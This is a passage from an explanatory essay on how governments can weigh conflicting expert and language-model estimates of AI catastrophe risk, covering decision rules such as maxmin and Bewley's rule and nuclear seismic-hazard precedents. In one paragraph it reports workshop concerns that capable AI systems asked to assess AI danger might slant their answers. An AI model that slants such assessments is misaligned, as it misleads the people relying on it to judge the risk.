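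Skill may still matter. With only 38 questions, luck in everyone's scores makes a real correlation harder to see. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI with general human-level abilities exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a longer record might not help much either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts using average log loss, or about a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overstating small risks.

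That conclusion goes too far, because counting how often rare events happen reveals much more than comparing average scores. If the second forecaster gave exactly 1% to each of 2,000 events, only about ten would happen, rather than the 20 implied by the forecasts. The harder problem is that skill at judging ordinary rare events might not extend to AI.

### Records, expertise and time

Without a decisive test, the government has to weigh less direct reasons for trusting some forecasters more than others. Superforecasters have the best record, but *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that they are the most accurate 1.5% of people who had volunteered for forecasting tournaments, where the questions are much clearer than those in most real decisions. Many short-range questions are also about rare events or slow trends, so forecasters who habitually expect little change are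 usually right, and they would be right every year until a catastrophe happened.

AI researchers know more about the technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they overestimate the danger, because people often enter the field believing that AI can change the world, and a technology that powerful could also do great harm. Selection can also lower the field's estimates, since people who think the work is too dangerous may avoid it or leave. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment to the cause. They also suspect that people worried about AI are overrepresented among forecasters, because forecasting overlaps with communities that care about existential risk. If they are right, the superforecasters' low estimates are more surprising.

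If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts, because earlier research found that such specialists did better. The later tournament results weaken that argument, since the two groups were about equally accurate.

Forecasters could also be weighted by how long they spent on the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of disagreement, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical member of the concerned group spent 31. Weighting the two groups' final medians by these hours gives 5.7%, compared with 10.1% at equal weights. But several of the concerned participants were AI safety researchers, who had probably thought about the question for years beforehand, and counting that time would favour the higher estimate.

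In a weighted mean, trusting one group less means trusting another more. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. Suppose an expert gives catastrophe a 20% chance and an analyst considers the expert 30% reliable. The analyst can count 6% in favour of catastrophe (30% of 20%) and 24% against it, and record the remaining 70% as ignorance. This seems more honest when no other forecaster has earned the remaining weight. But any probability from 6% to 76% is consistent with those figures, so a government with a 10% threshold still wouldn't know whether to act.

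### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one analyst writes a report that puts the risk at 25%, four colleagues read it and adopt its figure, and a sixth person independently arrives at 0.4%. The average of all six estimates is 20.9%, while the average of the two independent ones is 12.7%. With a 20% threshold, the government would act only if it counted the four colleagues' estimates as independent.

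Real overlap is harder to spot, because experts who use the same sources can still reach different figures. Lohn considers two experts who estimate 15% and 20%. If both started from 50% and found separate evidence, Bayes' rule combines their estimates into 4.2%. If they had instead reviewed the same articles and drawn different conclusions, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives 17.4%, close to the arithmetic mean of 17.5%. In this example, whether the experts share their evidence therefore matters far more than which average the government uses.

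Statisticians have a formula for how much overlap reduces the value of a large panel. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred forecasters are worth about nine independent ones. At 0.5 they are worth about two, and adding thousands more would not raise that number above two.

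### What 241 language models add

The language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* are an extreme case. They came from 33 developers, but the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than AI researchers gave for the same question. Such close agreement would be impressive in a panel of people.

Kauk's warning that the models echo their training data is based partly on the models' own explanations, 18% of which mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers' choices in training the models to behave well may also have shaped the answers. If Kauk is right, averaging the models with human experts counts the experts' published opinions twice. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 models together would provide about as much information as two independent forecasters.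 Nobody knows the real correlation, and it can't be inferred from how closely the models agree, because they would also agree if they had all copied the same mistake.

Simple copying doesn't seem to explain all of the results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models agreed more closely with each other but didn't give higher estimates. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar figures when developers keep published estimates out of the training data.

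AI systems now have a forecasting record too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results for one type of question in its benchmark. A government that gives superforecasters extra weight for their record would have to consider doing the same for these systems. But the systems' record, like the superforecasters', comes from short-range questions, and in the tournament, accuracy on such questions revealed little about whose long-term estimates to trust.

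### Does any estimate deserve weight?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. Like other sceptics, they object that AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory to make up for that lack. Astronomers, by contrast, can use physics to work out from small asteroid impacts how often large ones occur. Combining forecasters' guesses may only combine their shared biases. Shendruk (2026) likewise objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that averaging turns many baseless numbers into one.

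Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that it can't justify a ban by citing a guess that reasonable people reject. They want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates too, because calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast, and so is claiming that restrictions would increase it. One of their readers added that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also do good if the risk turns out to be high.

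A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act. If the threshold is 2% and the estimates are 0.4% and 25%, rejecting the measure means acting as though the higher estimate has less than a 6.5% chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a good reason to count lost freedom as a cost, which raises the threshold for restrictive measures, but not to give every high estimate a weight of zero. If a policy is worth its cost even when the risk is zero, the government can adopt it without consulting any forecaster.

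Another reader raised a different problem, which affects low estimates as well as high ones. If humanity were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an asteroid catastrophe would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the work that makes deflection possible. An expert who puts AI catastrophe at 0.4% may be assuming that governments will regulate AI. A government deciding whether to regulate should therefore ask each expert for two probabilities, one with regulation and one without.

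### Getting better judgments from experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists to set out how analysts might collect such judgments. (Lohn co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent of his own paper.) It treats expert judgment partly as a substitute for better tests. Evaluations usually measure what an AI system can do in controlled conditions, while a risk model needs estimates of what would happen against real attackers and defenders. But experts need test results too, because they struggle to give informed estimates without any data.

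Workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the relevant danger, such as biological weapons, and that such people are rare. They considered superforecasters a partial substitute, but doubted whether generalists could judge, for example, how much a particular AI ability would help at one step of a cyberattack. Language models acting as experts would be cheaper, and in some studies their estimates have closely matched those of people. Besides the models' shared training data, participants worried that governments would be using AI to assess the danger from AI, and that more capable systems might slant their answers.

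Jackson and colleagues favour combining the results of several risk models with different assumptions over looking for a single best model. Weather forecasters already average models this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to base such weights on. Jackson and colleagues point out that models can still be useful when their estimates of total risk differ, because they may all show one safety measure reducing the risk more than another. That helps a government choose between measures but not decide whether any is worth its cost. They think decisions about thresholds may instead need upper-bound estimates, and warn that many current models cover so few of the possible scenarios that their results are closer to lower bounds.

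## When should the highest or the lowest credible estimate decide?

Every weighted average reduces a panel's estimates to one figure, which doesn't show how far apart they were. Estimates of 4% and 6% have the same arithmetic mean as estimates of 0% and 10%. Some decision theorists think a government could reasonably treat those two panels differently. Their rules base the decision on one or both ends of the credible range, which is the span of estimates that the government accepts as reasonable.

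*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) illustrates the idea with two urns of black and white balls. You have watched a million draws from the first urn, and half were black. You know nothing about the mix in the second. If you had to give one probability of drawing black, you would probably say 50% for both urns, so a bet on either would have the same expected value. Many people would still rather bet on the first urn. Hill thinks this is reasonable, just as a doctor might be slower to recommend invasive treatment when a patient's test results conflict, even if the best guess about the disease is the same.

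### Judging each option by its worst estimate

Under the best-known of these rules, maxmin expected utility, a person calculates each option's expected result under every estimate in the range and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the conditions a person's choices must meet to follow this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally attractive options must be at least as attractive as either one, because mixing can hedge against not knowing the probabilities.

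The government's measure costs 1 and removes a quarter of the risk of a loss of 200. For the panel of five, whose estimates run from 0.05% to 60%, the expected losses at the two ends of the range are:

| Option | If the risk is 0.05% | If the risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | 1.075 | 91 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 120 |

Both options have their highest expected loss at the 60% estimate, 91 with the measure and 120 without it, so maxmin favours the measure. For any measure that has a fixed cost and only reduces the risk, the expected loss rises with the probability whether or not the government acts. Maxmin then depends only on the highest estimate and gives the same result as the highest-estimate rule.

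A pessimism weight makes the rule less extreme by taking both ends into account. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the best and worst cases in this way in the early 1950s. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci later developed a theory that separates the range, which describes what someone doesn't know, from that person's attitude to not knowing it. If the range runs from l to h and the threshold is t, the government acts when its pessimism weight is above

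(t − l)/(h − l)

For the panel of five and a 2% threshold, that is about 3.3%, so only a government with almost no pessimism would do nothing.

The same formula gives the weight that a worried expert needs on a panel of two. But an expert's weight is a judgment about whether that expert is right, and evidence can change it. A pessimism weight expresses an attitude, so no discovery about AI could show that a pessimism weight of 30% is better than one of 3%.

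A pessimism weight of one half can be defended if the government wants to limit how much it could regret its choice. If it acts and the lowest estimate, l, is right, it wastes 1 − 50l. If it does nothing and the highest estimate, h, is right, it misses a net gain of 50h − 1. The regret from doing nothing is larger whenever the midpoint of the range exceeds 2%, so minimising the largest possible regret leads to the same decision as a pessimism weight of one half. For the panel of five, the largest possible regret is 0.975 from acting and 29 from doing nothing.

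### The status quo and the burden of proof

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that considers the whole range of estimates rather than letting the highest or lowest decide. As *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains, a person who follows it keeps the status quo unless an alternative is clearly better under every probability in the range.

The result therefore depends on the status quo. Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner would only build AI that takes over if the risk were below 0.28%. The panel of five has estimates above and below that figure.

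| Status quo | What it takes to change it | Result for the panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues | Every estimate is above 0.28% | Development continues |
| Nobody builds the AI | Every estimate is below 0.28% | Nobody builds the AI |

In the first row, Bewley's rule is the lowest-estimate rule, because developers stop only if even the lowest estimate exceeds the threshold. In the second row, it is the highest-estimate rule, because one estimate above the threshold is enough to prevent building. The estimates and the threshold are the same in both rows. Whoever chooses the default decides which side has to prove its case, and for this panel that choice determines whether developers build at any threshold between 0.05% and 60%.

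The status quo could be continued development, since companies are already developing advanced AI. It could equally be the systems that exist today, since each new system is meant to be more capable than the last. Training a more capable system would then be the departure that needs everyone's support. A licensing law can also change the default without changing anyone's estimate, by requiring developers to show that their systems are safe instead of requiring a regulator to show that a system is dangerous before stopping it. Where separate developers each act on their own estimates, there may be no common default.

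Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) connect Bewley's rule to maxmin in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince that person it is wrong. They model the first kind with Bewley's rule, which requires every estimate in the range to support the choice, and the second with maxmin. They prove that someone who starts from Bewley's rule, and chooses an option with known odds unless every estimate favours the uncertain alternative, will follow maxmin.

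In Growiec and Prettner's model, not building is the option with a known outcome. Maxmin therefore gives the same answer as Bewley's rule with not building as the default, so it puts the burden of proof on building. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that always falling back on the known option is a demanding assumption, and that many people consider worst-case evaluation unreasonable.

### The case for the highest estimate

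The threshold for action already takes the size of the loss into account. The government's threshold is as low as 2% only because the loss is 200 times the cost of the measure. People who want the most worried credible expert to decide usually point out that wasting money on a needless safety measure is a much smaller mistake than allowing extinction, which is permanent. Using the highest estimate for that reason would count the loss twice.

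Irreversibility matters in a way the simple threshold leaves out, because a government that waits may learn more before it commits itself. Suppose building an AI system brings a benefit of 1 and risks a loss of 200. One expert puts the risk at 0.8% and the other at 0.1%, and the government trusts them equally. Building now has an average gain of 0.1. If waiting a year meant a loss of 0.1 but would reveal which expert is right, the government could wait and build only if the lower estimate was right, for an average gain of 0.3. This calculation supports delay when useful information is on the way, but it uses the arithmetic mean and doesn't require anyone to act on the worst estimate.

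The urn argument gives the highest-estimate rule more support. If the probabilities are little more than guesses, a government responsible for everyone's survival may prefer a guarantee to a good average. The space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in 1986, shows how a low estimate can mislead. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean of those figures is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3,100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two craft in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate, the highest of these figures, was the closest.

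But one case can't show that the highest estimate is usually best. Price's other example is the Titanic, but both cases are famous because the warnings proved right, and warnings that come to nothing are easier to forget. The engineers who warned about Challenger's seals had also designed them, whereas few people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe know as much about what would cause it.

### What "Big Bang, Low Bar" asks for

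Price argues that the greater the possible damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He objects that anyone who wants to set such a risk aside must meet a very high standard of proof, which the editorial made no attempt to meet. Borrowing from the philosopher Heather Douglas, he compares emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

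By itself, the principle requires investigation, just as emergency rooms run tests before surgery. Price proposes no particular restriction on AI, but he recommends that people concerned with short-term risks work with those concerned with long-term risks.

But two of his examples point towards restriction. The lowest estimate from the panel of five is 5,000 times the limit on acceptable risk that he takes from aviation accidents. And the Challenger engineers wanted NASA to postpone the launch, which went well beyond studying the seals. Using the principle to argue for a restriction therefore requires a further argument about what the restriction would cost and how much risk it would remove.

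Investigation usually requires few resources, so its threshold is low and the choice of rule matters less. Even the lowest estimate on this panel would meet a 0.01% threshold for an inquiry. The principle can therefore justify taking AI risk seriously without letting the most worried expert decide everything else.

Price also considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The first answer amounts to limiting the credible range to estimates from people with relevant knowledge, so it works only if someone can decide who those people are.

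### The case for the lowest estimate

A measure that passes the lowest-estimate rule has support from both camps, as long as they accept the same threshold, because even the most sceptical expert on the panel thinks it is worth adopting. It is an objectively rational choice in Gilboa and colleagues' sense, because the government can defend it to anyone whose estimate it considers reasonable. This also answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a democratic government can't justify restrictions with a guess that reasonable people reject.

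Using the lowest estimate also protects against alarm. If a hundred people joined the panel and all answered 99%, the lowest estimate would still be 0.05%. A government that worries about being frightened into costly laws would value this.

But the lowest-estimate rule lets one sceptic block a measure that everyone else supports. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the lowest estimate was 0.0001%, which would rule out any measure with a threshold of 0.0001% or more. Refusing a measure can also give up far more than it saves. On the panel of five, refusing the 2% measure saves at most 0.975 if the lowest estimate is right, but gives up 29 if the highest is. The rule is therefore better for identifying measures that a government can adopt at once than for rejecting all the others.

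### More confidence for higher stakes

The rules so far use the same credible range for every decision. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes widening the range as the stakes rise. He imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat about how likely the fumes are to reach the fields, but the governor judges that a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views, and approves the factory. The project then falls through, and someone proposes using the land to grow genetically modified maize instead. Its pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but both the benefits and the possible damage are a thousand times greater.

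Multiplying costs and losses by the same number leaves the break-even threshold unchanged, so a government using the usual formula would approve both projects or neither. Hill's governor is willing to rely on the experts' figure for the factory but not for the modified maize. Hill considers this reasonable because a more important decision calls for more confidence in the probabilities behind it.

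He makes the point precise with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that between one and 10,000 of them are red, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are. A small bet wins $10,000 unless the ball drawn is red, in which case it loses $1 million. A large bet multiplies both amounts by 1,000. Both bets break even when the chance of red is about 0.99%.

| Highest probability of red | Value of the small bet | Value of the large bet |
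|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, from the advisers | $9,989.90 | $9,989,900 |
| 1%, from what is certain | −$100 | −$100,000 |

Ordinary maxmin requires using the same row for both bets. Under Hill's version, a decision-maker can rely on the advisers for the small bet and rely only on what is certain for the large one, and so accepts the small bet and rejects the large one.

The rule combines a nested set of ranges with a function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient. A wider range carries more confidence because it excludes less, and the function sets how much confidence each level of stakes requires. For the panel of five, a government might use the middle estimate alone for minor decisions, the middle three for more important ones and all five for the gravest. Hill's rule doesn't specify how to decide once the range is chosen, so the government can apply either maxmin or Bewley's rule to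 it.

| Stakes | Range | Maxmin acts at thresholds below | Bewley's rule, with inaction as the default, acts at thresholds below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% only | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.5% to 20% | 20% | 0.5% |
| High | 0.05% to 60% | 60% | 0.05% |

When the stakes are higher, a government that uses maxmin is quicker to act, while one that uses Bewley's rule is slower to leave its default. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) develops the second kind of model, in which people have no settled preference when they are less confident than the stakes require. Demanding more confidence for higher stakes therefore isn't cautious in itself, because it can make a government less likely to intervene if its default is to let development continue.

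The definition of stakes also matters. In his 2013 model, Hill measures an option's stakes by its worst possible consequence. By that measure, even a cheap reporting requirement has the highest possible stakes, because humanity could go extinct with or without it. The government would then use the widest range for every decision about advanced AI, and Hill's rule would not reduce excessive caution. His later models allow other definitions. One based on how much difference the decision makes would distinguish a reporting requirement from a worldwide ban.

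### Hurricane models that disagree

In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) apply Hill's rule to insurers, who have to set prices using conflicting hurricane models. One leading modelling firm takes a weighted average of 13 models. Roussos and colleagues object that averaging discards the spread of the results, and that the weights are based on too little evidence. Usable records cover at most about 120 years, while the UK regulator wants insurers to fail no more than once in 200 years.

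Their worked example has ten models, whose estimates of the chance that a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year run from 0.61% to 0.92%. An insurer is pricing a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes, and has $5,000 of capital costs to cover. It ranks the models by past accuracy, starts with the best and widens the range of estimates by adding the next best in turn. It judges the stakes to be moderately high and so requires medium confidence, which here takes five models. The estimates from those five run from 0.68% to 0.76%, and under maxmin the insurer uses the highest.

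| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Hill's rule at medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Highest of the ten models | 0.92% | $5,920 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The last row doubles the average, as some insurers do when they distrust it. The resulting probability is far above that of any model. Hill's rule also adds a margin for disagreement, but the size of that margin depends on the models and on how much is at stake.

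The method is harder to use for AI. The highest hurricane estimate is about 1.5 times the lowest, but the highest estimate on the panel of five is 1,200 times the lowest, so adding or removing one expert can change the result far more. The insurer can also rank its models, at least roughly, by how well they reproduce past storms. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* suggests alternatives to this ranking, such as starting from a central estimate and adding others in order of distance from it. If no such method is defensible, only the full range of estimates is left, and even that may deserve only low confidence.

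A high-stakes decision would then need a wider range than the experts' own, in the extreme case 0% to 100%. With that range, maxmin always favours the 2% measure, and Bewley's rule always keeps the default. AI catastrophe is close to this case, because nobody can rank experts by how well they have predicted past catastrophes.

### One estimate at the edge

All these rules give great power to whoever decides which estimates are credible. Judging credibility raises the same questions as weighting forecasters, except that each expert must be either included or excluded. A small difference in judged credibility can therefore determine whether an expert's estimate decides the matter alone or has no influence.

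The 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants shows how much the choice of range can matter. Participants' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, while the two groups' medians were 0.12% and 20%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the lowest-estimate rule leads to action if the range runs between the medians, but not if it includes every participant's estimate. With a threshold of 30%, the highest-estimate rule leads to action only if the range includes every estimate.

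Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, and compare the choice to setting a significance level in statistics. Hill's nested ranges reduce this problem, because an extreme estimate can count in grave decisions without affecting minor ones. Another remedy is to require a minimum amount of support. For example, a government could act only if at least a tenth of a panel puts the risk above the threshold. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 47% of respondents gave AI-caused extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. At any threshold below 10%, the government would therefore act whether it required support from a tenth of them or a third, and no single respondent could change that. On a panel of five, one member could meet the one-tenth requirement alone.

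### Measures that carry their own risk

Some safety measures might create a risk as well as reduce one. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely. A ban might also prevent people from building AI that would have stopped a pandemic. Worst-case reasoning then applies both to restricting AI and to not restricting it, so it no longer automatically favours restriction.

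Suppose the measure still costs 1 and removes a quarter of the risk from AI, but adds a separate risk of losing the same 200. Two experts disagree about both risks.

| | Risk from AI | Risk added by the measure | Expected loss with the measure | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 60% | 1% | 93 | 120 |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 20% | 41.1 | 0.1 |

Maxmin compares the worst figure in each of the last two columns, 93 with the measure and 120 without it, and so favours the measure. But if an analyst collects a separate range for each risk and combines the highest figures, 60% and 20%, the measure's expected loss rises to 131 and maxmin rejects it. That combination is a view neither expert holds, much like the one Bates produced by mixing different people's answers to successive steps. It is better to treat each expert's whole view as one member of the range. Maxmin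 then favours the measure, but the arithmetic mean does not, because if both experts are equally likely to be right, the average loss is about 67 with the measure and 60 without it.

*Knightian uncertainty*, a critique of maxmin, uses a game to show how the rule can guard against a low expected value while ignoring a very likely loss. There are two boxes, each with drawers A and B, and you don't know which box you have. In the first box, drawer A gives a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning $99,300, which is worth $3 on average, and drawer B contains $2. In the second box, drawer A has the same odds but a prize of $99,500, which makes it worth $5 on average, and drawer B contains $10. Maxmin picks the drawer whose lowest expected value is higher. That value is $3 for A and $2 for B, so maxmin chooses A, which almost certainly loses $1,000.

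The rule protects only against uncertainty that the decision-maker describes as a range, which here is the uncertainty about the box. A government would make the same mistake if it used a range for the danger from AI but a single best guess for the danger from restricting it. The government should use ranges for both, as defenders of maxmin can reply, but the decision may then depend on which side has produced the more frightening credible estimate.

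### Changing plans and learning from experience

Worst-case rules can also lead people to abandon their own plans. An urn made famous by Daniel Ellsberg contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and will tell you whether it is yellow. If it is, you win a prize; otherwise, you have to bet on red or black.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning, because black and yellow together make up 60 of the 90 balls. Planning to bet on red might give only a one-third chance, since there may be no yellow balls. Maxmin therefore favours the plan to bet on black. But once you learn that the ball isn't yellow, the chance that it is black could be zero, while the chance that it is red is at least one-third, so maxmin now favours red. A government using maxmin could likewise promise to license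 an AI system if it passed a test and then refuse after it passed, even though it had planned for that result.

According to *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021), people who aren't neutral towards unknown probabilities have to relax either dynamic consistency, which requires them to carry out their plans, or consequentialism, which requires them to ignore outcomes that are no longer possible. Someone who keeps to black because the whole plan guaranteed a two-thirds chance gives up consequentialism. A government could do the same by writing its response to each test result into law beforehand. Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the conflict comes from stating dynamic consistency wrongly. In his view, the conflict disappears if the principle is applied to the contingencies that people envisage and plan for.

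Bewley's rule keeps the current policy unless every estimate supports a change. Without this requirement, a government whose estimates disagreed might drop a safety measure that cost 1 and later readopt it at a cost of 2, because some estimates would support each step. The drawback is that two governments with the same evidence may keep different policies indefinitely because they started with different ones.

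Experience may also have too little effect under the highest-estimate rule. If two experts put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, twenty safe years lower the weighted arithmetic mean to about 1.2%, but a government using the highest estimate would still put the risk at 10% for as long as it considered the first expert credible. It could drop any expert who had given what happened less than a tenth of the highest probability any expert gave it. The first expert would then be dropped after 23 safe years, or after seven if the cut-off were one half.

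## How did nuclear regulators choose between the mean and the median?

American nuclear regulators have long had to apply a numerical threshold to expert estimates that differ by factors of thousands. A nuclear plant must be able to shut down safely after an earthquake, so its designers need to know how much shaking to plan for. East of the Rocky Mountains, severe earthquakes are rare and the historical record is short, so much of the answer depends on expert judgment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a guide in 1997 that applied a threshold to the median of the estimates, and another in 2007 that applied a different threshold to the mean.

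### From experts' assumptions to a hazard curve

Baker (2019) warns that designing for the worst possible earthquake, which would avoid the need for probabilities, soon runs into conceptual problems. For example, a site might be 10 km from a fault that can produce a magnitude 6.5 earthquake and 30 km from a second fault, and the designer would have to judge which is worse.

Engineers can instead estimate how often shaking of each strength will occur. They measure it in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. For a level such as 0.25g, the calculation is

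annual frequency = sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year × chance that one shakes the site harder than 0.25g)

Suppose one fault produces an earthquake every 500 years, with a 5% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.25g. This fault adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such shaking. A second source produces a weaker earthquake every 50 years, with a 0.2% chance of shaking the site that hard, and adds 0.4 in 10,000. The total is 1.4 in 10,000 a year. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives a hazard curve, which falls as the shaking gets stronger.

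Experts disagree about how often each source produces earthquakes, how large they can be and how quickly shaking fades with distance, so analysts calculate a separate curve for each of many combinations of assumptions. At any level of shaking, the curves give a distribution of annual probabilities. A regulator can use its mean, its median or any other percentile, which seismologists call a fractile.

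The mean can be far above the median because the estimates spread out by multiplication. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, statisticians call the distribution lognormal, and

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

| 84th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 64th |
| 5 | 3.7 | 79th |
| 10 | 14 | 88th |

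With wide disagreement, the mean is therefore higher than most of the estimates that go into it.

### Two studies with similar medians

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, each calculated seismic hazard curves for the eastern United States. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that at most sites the two organizations' means differed significantly but their medians differed much less.

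The US Department of Energy (DOE), which has its own nuclear facilities, set seismic goals in terms of means, but its design rules didn't say whether the acceleration used in a design should be a mean, a median or something else. DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) tried to settle this, using results for Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina.

The Livermore study had 2,750 curves for that site. The highest one supplied 13% of the mean, and the highest 21, fewer than 1% of the total, supplied about half. DOE reports that the highest curve gave a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking above 0.25g, which seemed extremely high given the region's history. If the 13% applies at that level of shaking, the mean annual probability was about 3.7 in 10,000, and removing the top 21 curves would lower it to about 1.9 in 10,000, just under one of DOE's targets,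 2 in 10,000. A building designed for 0.25g would therefore meet that target only without those 21 curves.

Savannah River was probably not unusual. DOE points out that the Livermore mean generally lay above the 85th percentile at the sites in the study, and the laboratory found its estimates were close to lognormal. When the mean of a lognormal distribution is at the 85th percentile, it is about 8.6 times the median.

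Some of the extreme curves came from answers few people would defend. One Livermore expert's range for the time between earthquakes above magnitude 5 near Charleston, South Carolina, ran from 20 days to 2,290 years. Even a 1% weight on the 20-day figure would imply an average of one such earthquake every five or six years. The 2,290-year figure was also odd. It was longer than estimates of the time between earthquakes as large as the one that struck Charleston in 1886, and smaller earthquakes should be more frequent. Consultants who reviewed the study thought the experts hadn't received enough feedback to compare their answers with the historical record.

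Critics also singled out the ground-motion model of one participant, whom DOE calls Expert 5. He had combined a relationship from California with another from eastern North America, although shaking may behave differently in the two regions. The consultants found that his model generally conflicted with recorded data and recommended removing it. He later changed it himself. The model had the most influence at sites on rock, and DOE expected the change to matter less at Savannah River, which has deep soil. The revised Livermore mean there was lower by a factor of about eight at 0.20g, but that reduction can't all be due to Expert 5, because the other experts had also narrowed their ranges for earthquake rates and reconsidered how much shaking varies at random.

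The EPRI study had the opposite problem. One of its teams gave the zone around Savannah River a low probability of being active, despite past earthquakes nearby. The same consultants advised against using that team's input for the site. This kind of mistake is easy to miss in an arithmetic mean because it changes the mean so little. If nine of ten teams agree and the tenth wrongly answers zero, the mean falls by only a tenth, whereas if the tenth team's answer is a thousand times too high, the mean is about a hundred times too high.

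DOE's working group concluded that nobody should use either study's mean as the single hazard curve. It started instead with the two medians, leaving out Expert 5. Under DOE's method, engineers found the acceleration that each median curve gave at the target probability, took the geometric mean of the two, and multiplied it by 1.65 or 1.80 to allow for uncertainty. At the 2 in 10,000 target, for example, accelerations of 0.12g and 0.08g would have a geometric mean of 0.098g, and multiplying by 1.65 would give 0.16g. DOE called the multiplier a "pseudo-mean" correction. It restored a margin for disagreement that the median leaves out, but the most extreme curves did not determine the size of that margin.

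The choice between the studies could also decide whether a plant passed. In a study of spent nuclear fuel at plants facing decommissioning, the NRC accepted both sets of curves as reasonable. Four eastern sites had an annual frequency of earthquake-caused accidents above 4.5 in a million with the Livermore curves, but every eastern site was below 1.9 in a million with the EPRI curves. At a threshold of 3 in a million, those four sites would have failed with the Livermore curves and passed with the EPRI curves.

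### What the 1997 committee asked of experts

The NRC, DOE and EPRI paid for the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members, led by Robert Budnitz, spent four years on the problem. They concluded that hazard studies differed mainly because of their procedures. How an analyst collected and combined the experts' judgments could matter as much as the earth science.

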